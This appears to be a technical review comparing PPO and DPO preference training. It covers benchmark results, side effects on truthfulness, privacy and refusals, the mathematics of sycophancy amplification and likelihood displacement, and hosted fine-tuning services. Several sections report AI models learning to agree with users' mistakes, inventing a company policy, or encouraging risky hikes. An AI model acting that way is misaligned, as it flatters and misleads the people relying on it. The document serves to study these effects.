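Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 that PPO's results can depend heavily on tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, within five attempts. A basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (how much better each answer did than expected), using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained model raised it to 44.4%.

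The tuned version of PPO beat DPO in most of the tests. With Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, where PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and DPO solved none. The DPO model had started to write meaningless code. But PPO had much better feedback on this task, since it ran the model's own programs against tests, while DPO learned from a fixed set of right and wrong solutions.

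Iterative DPO did not solve the problem. On APPS, it used test results on the model's own programs and still scored 34.2% on the introductory problems, below the supervised model. A year later, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics, which suggests that the low score on APPS was not due to an inherent limit of the DPO loss.

Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, also with Llama 2 7B, shows how sensitive offline DPO is to its starting model and data. When the reference model had learned only from general instructions, 55.4% of the DPO model's answers were safe. Additional supervised training on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9% and PPO reached 99.5%, but PPO's answers were much more helpful. PPO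 scored 1.69 points higher on helpfulness than a public model trained on the same task, while iterative DPO scored 2.96 points lower than that model.

Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison the same year with Tülu 2 13B and five preference datasets. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). The whole safety advantage comes from training on Chatbot Arena votes, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the methods' safety scores differed by less than a point. Much of PPO's deficit in truthfulness also comes from a single dataset.

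The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. On UltraFeedback, the best of these datasets, DPO scored 61.0 and PPO scored 62.2.

More recent work still tends to find that offline DPO performs worse than reinforcement learning. *ProMedical* (2026) compared three methods on medical questions, using the same scoring rules for feedback in each. DPO reached an accuracy of 72.05%, compared with 74.20% for PPO and 76.39% for GRPO. But DPO was also the only method trained on fixed pairs rather than fresh samples, so the difference could come from the loss, the data or both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO takes four to eight times the resources to train that direct methods do, and recommends it mainly when the pairs cover too little or the developer wants abilities that go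 beyond them.

Published pipelines often use DPO for preferences and reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, as Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 do. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and used it to give feedback on newly generated answers.

### Truthfulness, bias, privacy and variety

The two methods share many side effects. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) fine-tuned three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the original Llama 7B. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers from about 100,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained separate copies with PPO and DPO. The table compares the finished models with the same models before fine-tuning.

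| Test | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of a text | No clear change | SFT raised toxicity slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down by 25% on average | SFT |
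| Revealing private information | Up by 12% on average | PPO and DPO |

PPO and DPO changed each result in the same direction. The preference data may explain the toxicity result. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones, so imitating the chosen answers teaches the model some toxic language, and comparing them with the rejected ones removes some of it.

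The results on stereotypes and ethics may partly have the same cause. In the stereotype test, the biased answer is always "yes", meaning that the model agrees with the statement. In the ethics test, the model is asked whether an action violates human morality, and the correct answer is also always "yes" because every action is wrong. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suspect that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they offer this only as an explanation for the stereotype results.

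The privacy test also depends on compliance. A user gives the model personal information and stresses that it is confidential, and the model is later prompted to reveal it. Preference training on helpful answers may simply strengthen the model's tendency to follow the latest request. The test does not measure whether the model reveals personal data that it memorised during pre-training.

Ivison and colleagues' results make it unlikely that preference training generally lowers truthfulness. Like Li and colleagues, they used HH-RLHF, but they started from Tülu 2, which had already learned from better demonstrations. Its truthfulness score rose from 56.6 to 60.0 with DPO and to 58.0 with PPO. Training on UltraFeedback instead raised it to 69.3 with DPO and 71.5 with PPO. The fall that Li and colleagues measured came mostly from the supervised stage, so imitating the answers in HH-RLHF is a more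 likely cause than training on the comparisons.

Loss of variety is harder to compare. In theory, DPO and RLHF concentrate probability on high-reward answers to the same degree, because they have the same optimum. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply under GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO, although the answers stayed about the same length. It fell less in the chat runs, perhaps because the reward model gives graded scores, while the mathematics checker marks answers only right or wrong.

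Offline DPO showed no such fall in entropy, but entropy was measured on the answers in its training data, which the starting model had written, so the measurement could have missed a loss of variety in what the trained model writes. Entropy also measures only how predictable the wording is. A model could become very predictable from token to token and still be able to solve a problem in several ways, or it could keep varying its phrasing while always using the same method. Rewarding higher entropy directly, to prevent the fall, did not keep entropy stable throughout training.

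## Why training on pairs changes behaviour the pairs do not mention

In Li and colleagues' tests, training on HH-RLHF with either PPO or DPO made models reveal confidential information more often, though nobody wrote the pairs to teach this. Training on pairs can cause such side effects in at least two ways. In *amplification*, a behaviour becomes more common because it tends to occur in answers that people prefer. In *likelihood displacement*, the chosen answer becomes less probable, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Amplification follows from the objective that RLHF and DPO share, while displacement depends on how each training step changes the network.

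### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The best policy for the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out how often a behaviour appears after training. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $g$ is the share of answers with the behaviour. Under the best policy, that average is

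$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\, e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The denominator is $Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO. Subtracting the share before training gives their Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

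(The original paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so its formula has $e^{\beta r}$.) The covariance is positive, and the behaviour becomes more common, exactly when the starting model's answers with the behaviour have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than its answers without it.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers show some behaviour, that people prefer those answers by 55 votes to 45, and that the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward gap is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, each answer with the behaviour gains a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, over the others, so its share becomes

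$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.4}{0.3 \times 7.4 + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5, and the share is 39%. A split of 55 to 45 in a hundred votes could easily look like chance, but if the preference is real, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ shows the behaviour in three answers out of four. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that a small systematic lean can matter more than large random errors because independent errors cancel out as votes accumulate, while a lean that many raters share remains in the fitted reward.

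For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, Theorem 1 becomes

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the share before training and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ with and without the behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model nearly always or nearly never does something. With the same votes and $\beta = 0.1$, a behaviour goes from 1% to about 7%, or from 95% to about 99%. A behaviour that the reference model never shows stays at zero.

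Training can make a behaviour more common even if raters don't care about it. Suppose raters respond only to warmth, again preferring the warm answer 55% of the time, and that before training 30% of answers end by offering more help. If 60% of the answers with an offer are warm, compared with 40% of the others, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy makes the offer in 37% of its answers. A developer who compared equally warm answers would find no preference for offers.

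The sign of the average reward can also differ from the direction of change, because the exponential gives extra weight to the answers with the highest rewards. For example, a behaviour might appear in 30% of answers before training. Answers without it all have a reward of 0. Of the answers with it, nine in ten have a reward of −0.1 and one in ten has a reward of 0.5, for an average of −0.04. At $\beta = 1$, the behaviour falls to 29.6% of answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 87%, nearly all of it from the few answers with high rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward reliably gives the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

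The arithmetic in the earlier example of lists and paragraphs also turns a majority preference into nearly uniform answers. To prevent this, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes splitting the KL penalty into two terms with separate settings, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy near the reference model. With the variety setting at 1 and a weak pull towards the reference model, the policy writes each answer about as often as people prefer it. In practice, the best results came from somewhere between that setting and ordinary DPO, possibly because some disagreement in the data is error, which a model should not reproduce.

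### How far real training follows the formula

These percentages assume unlimited votes, a network that can represent the best policy, and training that reaches it. A DPO run can end above or below the predicted share. Kruzhilov found that $\beta$ also scales the gradient. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the run at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore start with updates a fifth the size of those at $\beta = 0.5$, although it has to shift the log-odds of the behaviour five times as far (by 2 instead of 0.4). If both runs stopped early, the behaviour could be more common at $\beta = 0.5$, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

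The theorem also concerns the starting model's own answers, while offline DPO uses only the answers in its file. If another model wrote those answers, warmth and offers of help may go together in the file but not in the trained model's writing, or the reverse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO's optimum generally has no closed-form expression, only a condition it must satisfy.

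In one sense, the theorem applies exactly to any DPO run. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a trained policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward. But that reward exists only after training and may differ from what people wanted, so the result can describe how training changed the model's behaviour but can't predict it.

Tests of the prediction have mostly used other methods. Shapira and colleagues used best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. They split prompts into two groups: those where the reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistake, and those where it scored corrections higher. As $N$ grew, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second. *CriticHack* (2026) applied the reweighting formula to robots that learned to open drawers and stack cubes. Across 26 settings,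 the predicted changes in how often a robot handled the wrong object had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The predictions used only behaviour from before training, except that the strength of the reweighting was set to match the reward each run eventually reached. So the formula seems good at predicting which behaviours will become more common, but less useful for predicting by how much.

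### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

In the earlier worked example of a DPO pair, log-probabilities of −45 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one gave the same loss as −38 and −43, although in the first case the chosen answer had become about 150 times less probable than at the start.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call such a fall likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers when the loss has also dropped. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

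As the case for APO showed, a fall in the chosen answer's probability can be desirable if the model already writes better answers. But a pair contains no information about answers outside it, so whether the lost probability goes to better or worse answers depends on how the network generalises.

### Why similar answers cause it

All answers share the same weights, so a step that lowers one answer usually affects others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small DPO step on a pair. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in weight space that raise the chosen and the rejected answer fastest. Then

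$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|s_w\|^2 - \langle s_w, s_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \|s_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$ is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both answers.

Suppose the chosen answer's gradient has a squared length of 4 and the rejected answer's has 9. If their inner product is 1, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by $3C$ and the rejected answer's falls by $8C$, as intended. If the answers are more alike and the inner product is 5, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected answer's by $4C$. The margin still grows, so the loss still improves. Both can fall only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often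 found. If the chosen answer's gradient is longer, both can rise, which is also bad when the rejected answer is dangerous.

The formula explains why the chosen answer becomes less probable, but not which answers become more probable. Pairs of single-token answers help show which ones do. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, its *hidden embedding*, and multiplies this by a vector for each possible next token. The larger the product, the more probable the token. A DPO step on two tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

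Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers, the first of which runs from denial to agreement: "Never" is (−3, 0), "No" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 1). The score of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "No" by 1, while "Yes" rises by 3. Since "No" is a milder denial than "Never", the direction from one to the other also leads towards agreement. (The numbers are invented, and real training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token.)

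Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They prompted each model to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen and rejected tokens | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
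|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens were opposites, the tokens that gained notable probability were variants of the chosen one, such as "yes" in lower case, so even the fall to 0.03 did little harm. When the two were near-synonyms, words with the opposite meaning gained probability. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many pairs or tokens, or the supervised stage. But these runs used one prompt and one token per answer, and similar falls occurred without the supervised stage and with IPO in place of DPO, so none of these factors can fully explain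 displacement.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' formula for the chosen answer with the sign reversed, but it replaces gradients with embeddings, which take much less computation. The derivation assumes that training can set each embedding freely, which is not true of a real network.

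The score nevertheless worked well in tests. The team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final embeddings alone, did not predict the falls.

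CHES scores also depend on length. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Discarding high-scoring pairs would therefore tend to remove pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. To avoid teaching the model to write longer answers, the team filtered the data with a length-corrected version of the score.

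### Training on refusals can reduce refusals

Safety training often produces pairs of very similar answers. Razin and colleagues had two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests each write two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. They marked refusals as better than compliance, and if both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose between them. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

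On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. No pair ranked compliance above refusal, and the training was not meant to make the models more helpful. But two refusals differ mainly in wording, so a pair of them teaches the model little about refusing, and lowering the probability of one refusal can lower the probability of refusals generally.

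The team compared two remedies for the fall in refusals. Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the fall, while keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised the refusal rate well above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Training on more varied answers that other models had generated and people had labelled caused no displacement.

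Besides preventing displacement, filtering makes the intended behaviour clearer, because most of the remaining pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from each effect. Either could explain why DPO worked better in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment without pairs of two safe or two unsafe answers. In ordinary chat training, where DPO usually improves models, Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign and needs no remedy.

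### What later work has confirmed and revised

The main objection to filtering out similar pairs is that it discards useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue this in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, though they accept the account of displacement. Their method tries small random changes to the weights, checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers affected results more than how much better they were than the rejected ones. That qualifies the advice to collect clearly different answers, though answers of equal quality can still have very different embeddings.

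Adding a supervised term has also had mixed results. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a supervised term largely prevented the probability of chosen answers from falling, but did not test whether it would have fallen without the term. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO overestimates the reward of answers outside the data and, as a result, lowers the probability of preferred answers. Adding a supervised term does not solve the problem in that case.

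Another approach, from *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), changes the relative weight of the upward and downward pushes, which DPO treats equally. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely if the upward push has between 1.25 and 1.8 times the weight of the downward one. The method adjusts this ratio during training to keep it within such a range, and it improved benchmark results in several settings.

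*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to DPO's objective. The KL penalty is the sum of $t \log t$ over answers, weighted by their reference probabilities, where $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. This term is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at 1. That does no harm when the penalty covers all possible answers, because some ratios must rise when others fall. But the DPO loss is also consistent with a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that under this narrower penalty, those answers end at no more than 37% of their reference probability if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

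In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, making four passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became even less probable in every later pass. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a loss whose penalty is lowest at $t = 1$, the win rate stayed near 51% throughout. The new loss mainly protected against training for too long, since after a single pass models trained with either loss scored about the same on chat benchmarks, even though DPO had caused more displacement.

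*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It argues that lowering the probability of rejected answers the model was already unlikely to write also lowers the probability of most other answers, and that training on the rejected answers first reduces this squeezing by making them more probable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. Improbable rejected answers can't explain the refusal experiment well, since the models had written both answers themselves. But both causes may operate, since *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that, in tool-using agents, the effect grows when wrong answers resemble right ones and also when they are improbable.

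Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, so displacement can occur even with fresh samples. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of it in GRPO on mathematics problems. After a single update, some correct solutions were barely more likely, or even less likely, than before, typically when the wrong solutions were nearly right. Removing the downward push on wrong solutions lowered average performance by 1.3%, but reducing it only on the tokens that did the most damage improved performance. *GAW-PO* (2026) applies a similar idea to DPO by reducing the penalty on apparently correct tokens in rejected answers. Ordinary DPO worked best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02 and got much worse below that, whereas the reweighted version kept improving as $\beta$ decreased.

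Developers who plot the chosen answer's log-probability may still miss displacement if they look only at the start of training. In one run in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), that log-probability rose slowly before it began to fall. A good margin also does not guarantee that the model's behaviour has changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the use of DPO to teach a small Portuguese-language model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training accuracy reached almost 100%, but the model still complied with harmful requests, including some from its training data.

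## How developers customise a model with their own preference pairs

A company that wants a chat assistant to sound a particular way can upload a file of preference pairs to a hosted service. The service runs DPO on a finished model and gives the company private access to the result. The company chooses a few settings, but if the model is proprietary, it never handles the weights.

### Which services offer it

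OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027, but they have little reason to, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, along with every model tuned from them.

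Microsoft offers tuning of the same OpenAI models, with later end dates. As of June 2026, it planned to end training on the GPT-4.1 family for new customers on 14 October 2026. Existing customers could continue training until at least 14 April 2027 and use their tuned models until 14 October 2027.

*Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* announced preference tuning for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, but Google Cloud later set 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for those models. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026, but that entry does not mention preference tuning.

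Amazon offers DPO on three Nova models and many open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as one of the open-weight models, so developers can still run DPO on an OpenAI model through Amazon. Together AI also offers DPO, which it recommends mainly for refining a model that already works.

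### What preference pairs are good for

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for tasks where several answers would be acceptable but people prefer some to others, for instance because of their tone, their politeness or what they emphasise in a summary. For tasks with measurable results, it recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers.

Preference pairs are also a poor way to teach facts. A model trained to prefer answers with a shop's correct returns period over answers with a wrong one may still give a wrong period when a customer phrases the question differently, and what it learned will be out of date if the shop changes its policy. Having software look up the policy and add it to the prompt usually works better.

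The choice between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is less clear. OpenAI lists tone as a good use of both, and Microsoft advises most customers to start with supervised fine-tuning. Preference pairs are most useful when the developer can recognise a better answer more easily than write one, or when the model has a specific fault and answers that show it can serve as the rejected ones.

### Making the file

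Many companies already have some preference data. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)* suggests user logs, small annotation projects and A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions of a product. Developers still have to turn this data into preference pairs. An A/B test may show that one version did better on average, but a preference pair needs two answers to the same prompt, and the better version will have given the worse answer to some prompts.

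The services take a text file with one example per line. In OpenAI's format, each example has an input, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. The input usually contains a system message (the developer's standing instructions) and a user's question. OpenAI trains only on single-turn examples, so a developer cannot use them to teach the model how to behave partway through a conversation, such as a refund dispute. Amazon's format allows earlier turns as context before the two candidate answers.

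Recommended dataset sizes vary widely. Google suggests at least 100 to 500 examples, and AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends at least 1,000 pairs. OpenAI says that thousands to tens of thousands are generally better. It also says that the labels should be consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C.

### Training and choosing beta

OpenAI, Google and Together AI recommend supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO, though Together AI recommends it mainly when the data differs from what the model was trained on. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* says one or two passes through the data are typically enough.

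OpenAI accepts values of $\beta$ between 0 and 2, and chooses one automatically by default. In its 2025 guide, it suggests starting at around 1 but uses 0.1 in the example. Amazon recommends starting at 0.1, and Google recommends staying between 0.01 and 0.5.

A pair's weight in the update falls to 0.1 when the log-ratio gap reaches 2.2 at $\beta = 1$, but the gap has to reach 22 at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who starts at 1 and sees little change should therefore try a lower value before collecting more pairs. But Google warns that a value of exactly 0 stops the model from learning, because the loss is then always $\log 2$.

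The services also differ in which training metrics they report. Google reports the preference loss. Together AI reports the preference loss, the log-probabilities of both answers and the KL divergence from the reference model, so its customers can see likelihood displacement.

### A worked case: the trail guide

Microsoft's *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* is a training exercise about a fictional outdoor company. The company's assistant can answer questions about the trails, but users find it condescending. A typical user asks whether a moderate hiker could manage Knife's Edge, an exposed ridge with fixed ropes. The preferred answer says the route is a real challenge but achievable with preparation, and suggests starting with a guided trip. The rejected answer says the user probably shouldn't even be considering it.

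The file contains 275 such pairs. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini used a tone that a language model judged acceptable in 38% of its answers. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 72% without any tuning, so the company could get much of the improvement it wants by paying for a bigger model. Microsoft leaves readers to run the training and find the final score. It says the exercise tests the model on held-out prompts, but the code takes those prompts from the training file, so a high score could partly reflect memorised answers.

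In all three of the exercise's sample pairs, the preferred answer is more encouraging about the hike as well as more respectful, although Microsoft describes the fault as purely one of tone and says that DPO can correct it without altering factual knowledge. Two of the pairs concern a ten-year-old and a person with a knee injury. The preferred answer to the person with the injury is that the route "needs some planning", and the rejected answer is not to hike at all. A model could learn from these pairs either to be respectful or to tell people that they can do the hike.

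Adding pairs that separate the two would help, such as some in which the preferred answer politely advises against a hike and the rejected one cheerfully recommends it. The test set also needs questions whose correct answer is no.

### An example with results

OpenAI's 2025 guide gives before-and-after figures for a fictional company called Good Vibes Corp that wants enthusiastic customer service. Starting from ten questions, GPT-4.1 mini generated 490 more, then answered each question twice. Its instructions were to be "outrageously friendly" in the preferred answer, and to be terse and show no empathy in the rejected one. The developers trained the same model on 400 of the pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, two passes through the data and batches of eight, which comes to 100 updates. They skipped the supervised stage.

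GPT-4.1 then graded answers to 50 other questions from 0 to 4, where 2 meant pleasant and 3 meant visibly enthusiastic. The average rose from 2.525 to about 2.98. The test was narrow because the published code never shuffles the questions, so nearly all of the test questions are variations on one about faster shipping.

The grader also scored only tone. In the one comparison the guide prints, a customer asks about upgrading to faster delivery. The original model said this depends on the store's policies. The tuned model was warmer and said there was "a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed", although nobody had told it the company's policy. One answer doesn't establish a pattern, but a tone score can't detect this kind of mistake.

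There is also no comparison with the simpler option of prompting the untuned model. That model wrote all the preferred answers when given a one-sentence instruction to be friendly, so adding the sentence to every prompt might have worked at least as well as training. AWS's *Model customization* advises trying prompts first when a model's answers are acceptable but need a better tone. Tuning can still be worthwhile if it saves the cost of a long prompt or if the model often fails to follow its instructions.

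### Safety checks and side effects

After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harmful output, including violence, hate, illicit advice, instructions for self-harm and sexual content. Each category has its own threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the developer which category the model failed.

These checks cover only some of the ways tuning can go wrong. None of the 13 categories covers refusing harmless requests, flattering users or inventing a delivery policy. A trail-guide model that had learned to encourage injured hikers might pass them all. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

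There is little controlled evidence on side effects in customers' preference-tuned models. OpenAI's example measures only tone, and Microsoft's adds coherence, fluency and groundedness (whether the source material supports the answer). Neither tests refusals before and after training. Experiments on open models give some reason for concern. Ivison and colleagues, for example, measured a fall in safety after DPO on Chatbot Arena votes. But those voters often preferred unsafe answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether harmless pairs about parcels would also weaken refusals.

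A developer can test this fairly easily by giving the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after tuning. Training a second copy on the same pairs with shuffled labels would help separate the effect of the preferences from that of further training in general.

### Tuning to a group or a single person

The jobs described so far produce one model for all of a company's users, so they pool those users' preferences. The simplest alternative is to split the file by group and run DPO separately on each part. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) makes this practical because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so a company can store one large model and a small adapter for each group. An adapter for a single person is harder to train because few people will supply hundreds of comparisons.

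Personalised DPO can instead train one model for everybody, with information about the user $u$ as an extra input. The implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,u,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the rest of the loss stays the same. The normalising term still cancels, because both answers in a pair are for the same user. The model can then learn from everyone what a good answer is, and from each user's information whether that person wants it as a list or in paragraphs.

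A third approach shares most of the reward and gives each user a few weights of their own:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

As an invented example, suppose there are two shared rewards, one for brevity and one for warmth. A short, cold answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and a long, warm answer scores the reverse. For a user who weights brevity at 0.5 and warmth at 2, the warm answer's total reward is 1.5 higher, and the user would choose it 82% of the time. A user with the opposite weights would choose the short answer just as often. The system has to learn only two numbers about each new user, so it can learn a lot from a few comparisons.

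Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how valuable it might be to know a user's preferences. They fitted a statistical model to about 115,000 English-language votes from LMArena. The model predicts each vote from which language models wrote the two answers, how accurate a language model judged the answers to be, and 13 features such as length, tables and emoji. It also estimates how much people differ in the weight they give to most of these factors.

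The researchers then simulated users with different preferences and predicted how often these users would prefer a system's answer to the standard answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. A rate of 50% means no benefit. The rows use somewhat different prompts.

| What the user gets | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The one of ten models' answers that suits the average user best | 54% |
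| The one that suits this user best | 65% |
| The same, with preferences learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the user's preferences written into the prompt | 68% |
| The best of six models' answers, with and without such prompts | 77% |

So most of the gain from choosing among the ten answers comes from knowing both the prompt and the user. For example, the average user prefers an answer with a table, all else being equal, but 42% of users prefer one without. DPO on pooled votes would push the model towards tables for everyone.

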